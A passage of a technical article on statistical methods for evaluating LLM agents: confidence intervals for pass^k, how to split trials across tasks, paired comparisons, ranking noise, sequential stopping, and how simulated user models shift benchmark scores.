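The substitution fails when every trial passed or every trial failed, because the estimated standard error for pass^k, like the one for p, is then zero. The results are especially odd when k = n. Eight passes in eight trials give an estimated pass^8 of 1 with a standard error of zero, but seven passes give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.47.

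The estimated error can be zero even for a whole group of tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one category. Its measured pass^3 in that category is therefore zero, and so is the estimated error. But if the 18 tasks are a random sample, the upper 95% bound on its pass^3 for tasks of that kind is 15%.

Running at least 2k trials of each task partly solves the problem. The variance formula contains p^(2k), which 2k trials are enough to estimate without bias. An unbiased estimate of the variance for one task is then

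(C(c, k)/C(n, k))² − C(c, 2k)/C(n, 2k)

This variance estimate is still zero when every trial succeeds, and it is unreliable for any single task, but its errors tend to cancel out over many tasks. Adding the estimates for all m tasks and dividing by m² gives the squared standard error of the average pass^k on a fixed set of tasks.

### A perfect record on one task

A perfect record still allows a lower bound on p. As with a clean test for violations, the evaluator finds the value of p at which the observed result would happen only 5% of the time. The chance of n passes in n trials is p^n, so the bound is the value of p that satisfies

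p^n = 0.05

Because p^n is also the task's pass^n, the one-sided 95% lower bound on pass^n after n successes in n trials is exactly 5%, whatever n is.

| Trials, all passed | Lower bound on p | Lower bound on pass^4 | Lower bound on pass^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The last column never changes because pass^n is the chance of n passes in a row, and n trials give only one attempt at that. One success in one attempt can't rule out a 5% chance of success. More trials raise the bound on p, but when k rises with n, pass^k also requires more passes in a row.

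The evaluator can avoid this by choosing k first and then running many more trials than k. Even then, a strong claim about one task requires many trials. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a task's pass^8 is at least 80% takes 108 passes in a row.

This uncertainty matters to an operator who uses test results to choose which requests to automate. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 trials. If one of those tasks had been chosen before the test, its 20 passes would show only that p is at least 0.86. If p were 0.86, the agent would fail about one in seven customers who made that request.

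The evidence is much stronger for the average across tasks than for any single task, because each task separately tests whether the agent passes every trial. If an agent passes all eight trials on each of 50 tasks, the lower bound on its average pass^8 is 0.05^(1/50), or 94%. The bound applies to the average over those 50 tasks, and also over the wider population if the tasks are drawn from it at random, but one of the tasks could still have a much lower pass^8.

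### Intervals for one task

Besides the normal interval (the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors) and the Bayesian credible interval, evaluators commonly use two other 95% intervals for p. Wilson's method, from 1927, includes every value of p for which the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates each standard error from that value of p. Solving for the ends gives

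[c/n + z²/(2n) ± z × √( (c/n)(1 − c/n)/n + z²/(4n²) )] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes any value of p that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. The Bayesian intervals below use a uniform prior.

For a single task, raising both ends of an interval for p to the power k gives an interval for pass^k, because p^k rises with p. The table uses this method for every pass^k interval except the normal interval for pass^4, which comes from the exact variance formula. The last column is the chance that an interval calculated from eight trials contains a true p of 0.9.

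| Method | p after 6 passes in 8 | pass^4 after 6 passes in 8 | p after 8 passes in 8 | Chance of containing p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.45 to 1.05 | −0.35 to 0.78 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 56% |
| Wilson | 0.41 to 0.93 | 0.03 to 0.74 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.35 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.00 | above 99% |
| Bayesian | 0.40 to 0.93 | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 96% |

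The normal method does so badly mainly because its interval shrinks to a single point when an agent passes all eight trials, which an agent with p = 0.9 does 43% of the time. The other methods' results differ only slightly, and all of them leave a single task's pass^4 very uncertain after eight trials. For example, six passes are consistent with a pass^4 anywhere from 0.03 to 0.74.

To compare these methods, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, at each rate, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals contained it too often because they are wider than necessary. Normal intervals contained it too rarely, as did bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results.

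The same faults appear in real data. On a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain, the normal intervals extended beyond 1 for some models and had no width for others. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian method. They acknowledge that a uniform prior makes Bayesian intervals too wide when the true success rates all lie in a narrow range, but this problem shrinks quickly as more results come in.

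Some agent researchers already follow this advice. One test set in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has only 35 cases, so the paper reports Wilson intervals where counts are available. With 35 cases and a success rate near 50%, a Wilson interval extends about 16 percentage points on either side.

Milletarì and Kundu use normal intervals to compare a Qwen model before and after further training on each of 507 Thinkingbox tasks. They find that the pass rate changed significantly on 164 tasks. That count is probably a little high, because about 25 tasks would show a significant change by chance if no pass rate had changed, and because normal intervals are too narrow when pass rates are near 0 or 1. For example, an improvement from no passes in 40 trials to four in 40 is significant by the normal method, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.12.

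### Intervals for a whole test

The average success rate over tasks doesn't determine the average of p^k, so raising the ends of its interval to the power k doesn't give a valid interval for pass^k. Bowyer and colleagues say that pass@k needs a Bayesian model with separate levels for the tasks and for the agent as a whole, and that they don't know how best to construct a non-Bayesian interval for it.

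Milletarì and Kundu calculate the standard error of pass^k directly. For a fixed set of tasks, the squared standard error is the average of the exact variances divided by the number of tasks. For a population of tasks, the evaluator adds the variance of p^k across tasks to that average before dividing. For example, with 50 tasks, agent B's pass^8 of 80% has no margin of error for those tasks and a 95% margin of 11 points for the population.

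Resampling whole tasks gives a population interval without a formula. The evaluator calculates C(c, k)/C(n, k) for each task, then draws m tasks at random with replacement and averages their scores. The evaluator repeats the drawing and averaging thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. All trials of a task stay together, so repeated trials don't count as extra tasks.

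These intervals are often wide. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) measured how far GPT-5.4's average over three trials fell when tests varied the user's persona. On airline tasks it fell 10.0 points, with an interval, found by resampling tasks 10,000 times, from a 7.2-point rise to a 27.8-point fall. The intervals for retail and banking also included zero, but the one for telecom, a fall of 12.3 to 38.9 points, did not. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, applied the same method to a ranking of command-line agents and found that the top two were statistically tied.

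Resampling tasks gives an interval that is too narrow unless the test has plenty of tasks, a weakness Bowyer and colleagues found in small tests. Their finding applies when k equals n because each task then contributes a single 0 or 1, just like a question in their simulations. If every task has a perfect record, the interval has zero width.

A simple alternative for pass^n is to apply the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson method to the number of tasks passed every time, with m in place of n. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson method this way for pass@n, counting the tasks that never pass. Swapping passes and failures gives the interval for pass^n. This Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for any number of tasks, provided they are independent draws from the population.

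The multilevel Bayesian model also works for smaller values of k. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, each group with its own success rate, the same structure as repeated trials of separate tasks. Only the Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error had too little coverage when there was little data. The test favoured the Bayesian method, however, because the data were simulated from the same model that the method assumed.

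For an evaluator who cares only about the tested tasks, resampling trials instead of tasks works for the average success rate but not for pass^k. If a task has four passes in five trials, five draws with replacement will sometimes miss the failed trial and produce five passes. The resampled scores average (c/n)^k, so resampling brings back the shortcut's bias.

| Method | Kind of claim | Use with pass^k |
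|---|---|---|
| Average of the exact variances | Fixed set | Yes, ideally with at least 2k trials |
| Resampling trials or whole runs | Fixed set | No, suits only the average success rate |
| Resampling whole tasks | Population | Yes, with a few hundred tasks or more |
| Wilson or Clopper-Pearson on tasks passed every time | Population | Only when k = n |
| Multilevel Bayesian model | Population | Yes, if the model suits the tasks |

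### BC-Bench's five runs

A coding benchmark from Microsoft shows how much the choice of method matters. In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) gave agents 101 real bugs to fix in the company's Business Central accounting and management software, and ran each agent on the full set five times. They calculated a success rate for each run and resampled the five rates 10,000 times. Claude Opus 4.6, using GitHub Copilot, averaged 65.1%, with a 95% interval from 62.6% to 67.6%.

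Sun and Hansen state that this interval covers only variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. A margin that applies to Business Central bugs in general must be much wider. In their paper, the agent failed 176 of its 505 trials, and the failures fell on 50 of the 101 tasks. Treating the 101 tasks as a random sample gives a margin of 7.0 to 8.7 points, depending on how the failures were divided among those 50 tasks. This is about three times the published 2.5.

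Five run scores are very few to resample, even for a fixed-set claim. If single-run scores follow a bell curve, 95% intervals from the basic version of the method contain the true average only about 85% of the time. Sun and Hansen use an adjusted version, but the adjustment can't add information to the five scores. The variation within each task gives a steadier estimate because it draws on all 101 tasks. Calculated that way from the same failure counts, the fixed-set margin is between 1.7 and 3.1 points, so the published margin is about the right size for the claim it supports.

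BC-Bench also reports pass^5, without an interval. The same agent fixed 51 of the 101 bugs in all five runs, a pass^5 of 50.5%. Resampling the runs could not give a sensible interval, because no resample would score below 50.5%. A task with five passes keeps them in every resample, and a task with fewer passes can sometimes get five by chance. The average resample would score between 51% and 56%, depending on how the failures were divided among the other 50 tasks.

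The Clopper-Pearson method, applied to 51 of 101 tasks, gives an interval from 40% to 61% for the population. This interval is also safe for the 101 tasks, but wider than necessary. A narrower interval for those tasks would need more than five runs, because the exact variance at k = 5 depends on p^10, which five runs can't estimate without bias.

Small differences in pass^5 therefore mean little. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code had a higher average than GitHub Copilot (68.5% against 65.1%) but a lower pass^5 (49.5% against 50.5%), a difference of one task. Sun and Hansen tested the difference in averages by comparing the number of passes on each task, and it was not significant either (p = 0.075).

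Larger differences need a paired comparison. Through GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 51 bugs every time and Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 39, a lead of 12. Whether chance could explain this lead depends on how many bugs only one of the models fixed every time. If there were 20 such bugs for Opus 4.6 and eight for Opus 4.5, a sign test, which treats each of these bugs as a coin toss, would give a p-value of 0.04. With 24 and 12, the p-value would be 0.07. Readers need the results for each task to judge the lead, because the two pass^5 scores would be the same in both cases.

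## How many trials, and on how many tasks

An evaluator who can run 400 conversations could test 400 tasks once each, 100 tasks four times each or 20 tasks 20 times each. These splits give different margins of error. The best one depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate the average success rate or pass^k, and on whether the claim covers only the tested tasks or a wider population of tasks.

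### The variance of the average

If the tasks are independent draws from a population, a single trial has variance B + W, where B is the between-task variance and W is the average within-task variance. Trials of different tasks are uncorrelated, but two trials of the same task have covariance B because they share p and so tend to pass or fail together.

Milletarì and Kundu get the variance of the average by adding up these covariances over every ordered pair of trials and dividing by (m × n)². There are m × n pairings of a trial with itself, and m × n × (n − 1) pairings of two different trials of the same task:

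variance = [m × n × (B + W) + m × n × (n − 1) × B] / (m × n)² = B/m + W/(m × n)

Pooling the trials as if each were a separate task ignores the correlation between trials of the same task. For m tasks with n trials each, it gives a variance of (B + W)/(m × n), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance within them. The true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, where the ICC is B/(B + W). Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each, with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ICC was about 1/3 and the factor about 7.3, so the 400 trials gave as much information about the population of tasks as 55 trials on separate tasks would. As a result, the correct standard error was 0.073, while the pooled one was only 0.025. As the number of trials per task rose to 100, the pooled error kept shrinking, but the correct error levelled off because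 there were still only 20 tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they give the correct variance later in the same paper. When tasks differ in difficulty, the pooled formula gives too large an error for claims about a fixed set of tasks. For claims about the population of tasks, it gives too small an error unless each task gets only one trial, in which case it is correct.

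### Splitting a fixed budget

Mustahsan and colleagues' advice on budgets is sound. If the total number of trials is fixed, W/(m × n) stays the same however the evaluator divides them, and only B/m changes. Adding tasks therefore always lowers the standard error of the average. In their example, B is five times W and the budget is 400 trials. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Running 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47%. The pooled formula gives the same error for all three designs, so an evaluator who uses it won't see the benefit of following the advice.

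This calculation assumes that new tasks are free. A policy task with only one right outcome takes a lot of work, and Yao and colleagues ran each of their shop tasks more than 40 times just to check it. If writing and checking a task costs as much as R trials, the number of trials per task that gives the most precise population average for the money is

n = √(R × W/B)

If adding a task costs as much as running 50 trials, the best number of trials per task is seven when the between-task variance B equals the within-task variance W, and three when B is five times W.

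An unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k trials of each task, so running one trial on each of as many tasks as possible does not work when k is greater than 1. Suppose p varies across tasks following a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1, with density 4p³. Most tasks are then easy for the agent and a few are hard. The average of p^k is 4/(4 + k), so pass^1 is 0.80 and pass^4 is 0.50. The table gives the standard errors from 400 trials.

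| Tasks × trials | Average success rate, population | pass^4, population | pass^4, tested tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 0.020 | no unbiased estimate | no unbiased estimate |
| 100 × 4 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 50 × 8 | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.041 | 0.074 | 0.036 |

To estimate pass^4 for a whole population of tasks, 100 tasks with four trials each are better than 50 tasks with eight. An evaluator who cares only about a particular set of 50 tasks has no tasks to add but can run more trials. Going from four trials per task to eight reduces the error for that set from 0.058 to 0.037, and 16 trials reduce it to 0.025. The error for the population falls much more slowly over the same steps, from 0.071 to 0.055 and then 0.048. More trials can't bring it below 0.041, because the 50 tasks are only a sample of the population.

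Running more trials on fewer tasks can give a smaller error for pass^k, even when new tasks take no effort to create. If p were 0.9 on every task, 50 tasks with eight trials each would give an error of 0.045 for pass^4, slightly less than the 0.047 from spreading the same 400 trials over 100 tasks. Eight trials contain 70 groups of four, and extra tasks reveal nothing new when p is the same on all of them. But real agents often vary more from task to task than the beta example, which strengthens the case for adding tasks. The GPT 5.4 agent on τ²-bench, for instance, had the same average of 0.80 as that example but a pass^4 of 0.60.

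An evaluator who can't run k trials of each task could combine information across tasks. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues do this for pass@k in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* by fitting a distribution of success probabilities to the whole set of tasks. The same approach would work for pass^k, but the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

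### Trial counts for different purposes

Finding unstable tasks takes more trials than most tests use. If an agent follows policy on a task with probability p = 0.9, it fails at least once in 34% of four-trial tests, 57% of eight-trial tests and 88% of 20-trial tests. It takes 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Four trials expose most tasks with p near 0.5, because they produce both a pass and a failure about 88% of the time.

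Estimating pass^k to a chosen margin depends heavily on the kind of claim. The table uses the beta example and 95% margins for pass^4.

| Margin | Fixed set of 50 tasks | Population, four trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 trials each (250 in total) | 97 tasks (388 trials) |
| 5 points | 16 trials each (800 in total) | 385 tasks (1,540 trials) |

No number of trials on 50 tasks would bring the population margin below eight points.

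Some developers have tried to choose the number of trials by experiment. *VitaBench* (2025), from the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, has 400 tasks in food delivery, local services and travel, with a simulated user but no written policy. The team ran 32 trials, repeatedly drew smaller groups from them, and compared each group's average with the average of all 32. Averages of four trials had a mean squared error 77.5% lower than single trials. The team considered the further gain from eight trials marginal and chose four.

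When an evaluator draws four trials at random from a pool of 32, the expected squared error is 77% lower than for one trial. This percentage would be the same for almost any agent, because it doesn't depend on the scores. With eight trials the reduction is 90%, so going from four trials to eight more than halves the remaining error. The experiment can't show whether the extra trials are worthwhile, because that depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

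The experiment also concerned only the average score. On the 100 *VitaBench* tasks that combine several services, OpenAI's o3 had the best average, 30.0%, and passed six tasks in all four trials. For six of 100 tasks, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for pass^4 is 2% to 13%. Claude 4 Sonnet also passed six tasks in all four trials, although its average was 23.0%.

### Comparing two agents

Pairing scores by task can greatly reduce the standard error of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu scored a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks from Thinkingbox-Bench before and after further training. Its average rose from 0.534 (standard error 0.033) to 0.627 (standard error 0.035). If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference of 0.093 has a standard error of 0.048 and just misses significance. The standard error calculated from the paired differences is only 0.011, so the improvement is clearly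 significant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

m = 7.85 × [D + (W₁ + W₂)/n] / d²

tasks, where W₁ and W₂ are the agents' average within-task variances and D is the variance, from one task to another, of the difference between their success probabilities. Suppose both agents have the within-task variance of the beta example, 0.13, and D is 0.0225. Detecting a five-point difference in the average for the population then takes 908 tasks with one trial each, 280 with four or 176 with eight. For a fixed set of 50 tasks, D drops out and each agent needs 17 trials per task.

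Differences in pass^k are harder to detect. If both agents resemble the beta example, eight trials on each of 50 fixed tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in pass^4. Detecting a ten-point difference takes 16 trials per task.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses two paired tests on desktop tasks, with three trials of each task before and after a change to the agent or its instructions. McNemar's test looks only at tasks that change status. If b tasks newly pass every time and c tasks stop doing so, the test statistic is

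(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks change status, for example, the split must be at least 21 to 9. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of passes on each task. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases.

McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon test can give different results for the same change. Clearer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 0.612 to 0.673, with a net gain of 22 tasks passed every time. This gain was significant under McNemar's test, but the rise in the number of passes was not significant under the Wilcoxon test. For Kimi 2.5, the same change produced a net gain of nine tasks, which was not significant, and an average rise of 0.14 passes per task, which was. McNemar's test suits an operator who will automate only tasks that the agent passes every time, while the Wilcoxon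 test suits one who wants to know whether a change helped at all. The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, because reporting whichever one is significant produces more false positives.

A change of status on one task is weak evidence that the agent has changed. In the beta example, if an unchanged agent were tested twice, with three trials per task each time, about 34 tasks in 100 would change status. On average, 17 would appear to improve and 17 to get worse.

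### Ranking many agents

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. In each task the agent must fix a failed request to an online service and finish the job, with no customer or written policy. The models' pass^5 scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. To see how much of this 44-point spread could be luck, Wan and colleagues simulated 19 equally good models. The gap between the best and worst, which they call the noise floor, was about seven points.

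Luck therefore can't explain the whole spread, and pass^5 separated the models better than the average did. The averages ranged from 68.5% to 89.0%, but most of that range came from one weak model, GPT-5.4 mini. Without it, the averages span 8.4 points, and a similar simulation would give them a noise floor of up to about six points. The pass^5 scores of the remaining 18 models span at least 20 points.

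A noise floor for the whole group doesn't show that any two neighbours in the ranking differ. Nineteen scores spread over 44 points have an average gap of 2.4 points between neighbours. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* examines a Terminal-Bench ranking in which 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours were no larger than noise, and the agents ranked fifth to 13th scored within five points of each other.

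The simulated noise floor is also too low if the tasks are related, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. All 467 tasks come from 13 invented software environments. The longest tasks have 20 linked steps. There are 11 of these, each from a different environment, so every model has 55 trials but only 11 independent tasks. Models scored between 43.6% and 72.7% on them, and every model's 90% interval overlapped every other's. Treating the 55 trials as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide.

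Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. If two independent scores have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors between them is significant, but their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors. Hariri and colleagues also allow an evaluator to name a winner when the gap exceeds 1.645 times its own standard error, which is less strict than waiting for the intervals to separate.

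The same grouping matters when evaluators look for broken tasks. On 18 of the 226 multi-step tasks in APIFlow-Bench, all 19 models failed all five trials, for 95 failures per task. If those trials were independent, the upper 95% bound on the pass rate for one of these tasks would be 3.1%. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so Wan and colleagues count models instead of trials. They conclude only that up to 14.6% of similar models might pass such a task at least once in five trials. They also found that the instructions for these tasks omit some steps the scoring program checks, but a reference solution passes, so they leave open whether the tasks are faulty or just too hard.

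A ranking also involves many comparisons. Nineteen models form 171 pairs, so if all were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find about nine false differences. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Tests that kept each project's tasks together reduced this to 3.5%.

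Ameur and colleagues recommend publishing a range of ranks for each agent, which is much harder to misread than a league table. The best rank is one plus the number of agents that tests show to be better, and the worst is the total number of agents minus the number shown to be worse. Among 19 agents, one that clearly beats four and clearly loses to two would have a range of 3 to 15.

### When more tasks do not help

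Adding tasks can't fix every ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For models tested on m tasks with s scaffolds, it is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task/m + V_scaffold/s + V_rest/(m × s))

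V_model is the variance in overall ability between models. V_task measures how much a model's relative standing depends on the task, V_scaffold measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and V_rest is the remaining variation. As the number of tasks m grows without limit, the terms that contain m shrink to zero, but V_scaffold/s remains. If V_scaffold equals V_model and the benchmark uses two scaffolds (s = 2), reliability cannot exceed 0.67.

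Many benchmarks would rank models only slightly more reliably if they had more tasks of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.097, while the reliability itself ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The scaffold can also greatly change the gap between two models. In the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with one scaffold and by half a point with the other.

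An operator choosing between complete agents doesn't have this problem, because each agent includes its scaffold. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. But like the ICC, reliability rises when the things compared vary widely, so a benchmark that includes some very weak agents can have high reliability and still fail to separate the top five. The data also contain few repeated trials, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate an agent's inconsistency from its strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks.

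To rank agents across many kinds of work, they recommend dividing the tasks among several benchmarks. They project that this would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 without adding tasks. A company that needs only a refund agent would gain little from testing candidates on web browsing and scientific programming.

### Stopping a task at its first failure

An evaluator who wants only pass^8, the share of tasks passed on all eight trials, can stop each task at its first failure without changing the result, because that task already scores zero. In the beta example, this reduces the average number of trials per task from 8 to 4.7.

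If trials stop at the first failure, the pass rate c/n underestimates p on average. With p = 0.8 and a limit of eight trials, the average pass rate is 0.61. An agent that fails the first trial gets a rate of zero, with no later trials to raise it, while one that passes continues until it fails or reaches the limit. The standard estimate of pass^k also uses c and n, so it is wrong for the same reason. Rerunning only the failed trials makes the pass rate too high. If each failure gets one retry and a pass replaces it, an agent with p = 0.8 appears to succeed 96% of the time.

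The share of tasks that pass all of their first k trials is still an unbiased estimate of pass^k for every k up to the limit, because a task with success rate p does so with probability p^k. For k = 1, this estimates the average success rate. These estimates use less of the data than the standard ones, but the evaluator can run the saved trials on new tasks. With a limit of four trials in the beta example, each task takes 3.0 trials on average, so 400 trials cover about 132 tasks. The standard error of pass^4 for the population is then 0.044, compared with 0.050 for 100 tasks with all four trials run on each.

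This design suits an evaluator who wants only a score for the whole test. It gives very little information about individual failed tasks, because testing may stop after a single trial both on a task the agent can never do and on one it usually passes. An operator deciding which requests to send to staff needs the full set of trials.

### Looking at the results before the test ends

Evaluators may also watch the running average and stop as soon as it looks decisive. With ordinary confidence intervals, each look adds another chance of error. Four evenly spaced looks raise the false positive rate of a test at the 5% level to about 13%. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a ranking of poker-playing agents in which the evaluator stopped at the first favourable look, and 61% of the entries with no real advantage appeared to have one.

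A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one for each point at which the evaluator might look, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop or continue at any time, for any reason. A common version extends on either side of the average by

s × √( 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/0.05) )

where t is the number of observations so far, s is their standard deviation, and ρ is a number that the evaluator fixes in advance to make the interval narrowest at a chosen t. The formula is an approximation that improves as t grows, and exact versions exist for results with known limits, such as scores between 0 and 1.

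Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. If an agent passes 80% of 400 tasks, with one trial each, an ordinary interval extends 3.9 percentage points on either side, while a confidence sequence tuned for 400 observations extends 6.1. Ameur and colleagues simulated tests of up to 3,000 conversations, checking the intervals after each conversation. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for confidence sequences.

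The guarantee assumes one unchanged agent and tasks drawn independently from the population. Ameur and colleagues point out that it fails if the tasks come in related groups, if the evaluator draws tasks from a small benchmark without replacement, or if someone updates the agent partway through. When tasks have several trials, each observation should be the average over one task's trials. For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, each observation should be the score from one complete run through the set, and a handful of such runs is too few for the approximate formula.

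Most agent tests don't need continuous monitoring. An evaluator who plans in advance to check the results four times can divide the 5% error rate equally among the checks and use a 98.75% interval each time. At 400 tasks, this interval extends 5.0 percentage points on either side, which is narrower than the confidence sequence, and the evaluator can still stop the test early.

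## How simulated users and shared test conditions affect the result

Adding trials or tasks narrows the margin of error but doesn't change the conditions that all the conversations share. In most tests, one model plays every customer and one program scores every trial. If either raises or lowers the agent's success rate, it does so throughout the test, so the spread of the scores doesn't show the effect.

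### Two effects of a simulated user

More trials average out the random changes in a simulated user's wording, which are part of the within-task variance. But the simulated user's habits, such as how much it reveals in its first message or how easily it gives up, come from the model that plays it (the user model). An agent may do better on average with one user model than with another, and running more trials with the same user model doesn't average out that difference.

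Research on judging models has dealt with the same problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives separate variance terms to the system under test, the test item, the judge and their combinations. If we treat user models in the same way, the variance of one agent's average success rate becomes

variance = B/m + V_user/u + V_task×user/(m × u) + W/(m × u × n)

u is the number of user models, and n is now the number of trials of each task with each user model. B and W are the between-task and within-task variances from the basic formula. V_user is the variance in the agent's average across user models, and V_task×user measures how much the effect of the user model differs between tasks. Only adding user models can reduce V_user/u.

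The table shows the standard error for a fixed set of 50 tasks, so it leaves out the B/m term. It assumes that the within-task variance is 0.13, the standard deviation between user models is five percentage points, and each user model has the same effect on every task.

| Trials per task | User models | Standard error from trials alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |
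| 20 | 1 | 1.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 4, one trial each | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 4, five trials each | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |

Four trials spread over four user models give a more accurate average than 20 trials with one user model. The choice of judge can matter even more. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on a chat benchmark to the choice of judge when a test uses one judge and one answer per question.

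If two agents are tested with the same user models, V_user cancels out of the comparison because a helpful user model raises both scores. The comparison is still affected if a user model helps one agent more than the other, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that effect either.

Mixing user models also changes what pass^k measures. Suppose an agent always passes a task with one user model and passes it with probability 0.6 with another. The probability that two trials both pass is 0.68 if they share one randomly chosen user model, 0.60 if each user model is used once, and 0.64 if the user model is chosen at random separately for each trial. Choosing separately is closest to the idea of k separate customers, so a report should state how it assigned user models to trials.

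### Seven user models and one agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured the effect of the user model directly. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tested it with seven different user models on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The agent's score, averaged over four sets of tasks, ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

Each user model had only one trial of each task, so some of this spread is luck. All seven user models faced the same tasks, so equally helpful ones would score differently only because of within-task variance. That variance is at most p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so each overall score has a standard error of at most 2.2 points. The next table compares the actual gaps with the gaps that seven equally helpful user models would exceed only 5% of the time.

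| Tasks | Gap between highest and lowest score | Gap that luck would exceed 5% of the time | Gap without GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone support (114) | 13.2 points | 11 points | 13.2 points |
| Airline (50) | 28.0 points | 22 points | 12.0 points |
| Shop (114) | 29.8 points | 16 points | 16.7 points |
| Banking (97) | 4.6 points | 21 points | 4.6 points |
| Average of the four | 15.2 points | 9 points | 7.6 points |

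The overall gap of 15.2 points is too large to be due to chance alone. After subtracting the noise, the standard deviation between user models is about five points. But much of that variation comes from GPT-5.4-mini, and the other six overall scores differ by no more than could be expected from chance.

With 50 airline tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 5.3 points. If all seven user models had the same effect on the score, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 14 points. The actual gap is 28 points, which is too large to attribute to chance. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the gap is 12 points, about what chance would produce on average among six equivalent user models. On the shop and telephone tasks, some difference seems to remain among those six.

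The upper limit on how much chance could make the scores differ is probably too high. On the banking tasks it would allow an average gap of about 14 points, but the seven scores lie within 4.6 points of each other. The agent must have passed and failed mostly the same banking tasks whichever model simulated the user.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated user obeyed its own instructions, and found at least one breach in 24.4% of the successful conversations. The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. This breach lowered the success rate by 4.3 points on average, and in some cases the rate rose. Abandoning or changing the goal was rarer but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

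An agent can therefore have a high success rate even when the simulated user is faulty. As the simulated user, Qwen3.6-35B followed all its instructions in only 61% of conversations, about as often as GPT-5.4-mini, yet the agent scored 0.779 with it. A user who discloses information too early can also weaken a test of policy compliance, even when the task succeeds. In one telephone task, the simulated user opened by giving its name and number, so there was no way to tell whether the agent would have asked for them. In successful conversations with users who disclosed information early, the agent made about one fewer tool call.

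The breach figures depend on Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the criteria and applied them. One author checked a small sample by hand.

### Comparisons with human users

Averaging over many user models would give the agent's success rate with a typical simulated user. That rate would still be wrong for people if simulated users share habits that people lack, so two studies replaced the simulated user in τ-bench with human participants.

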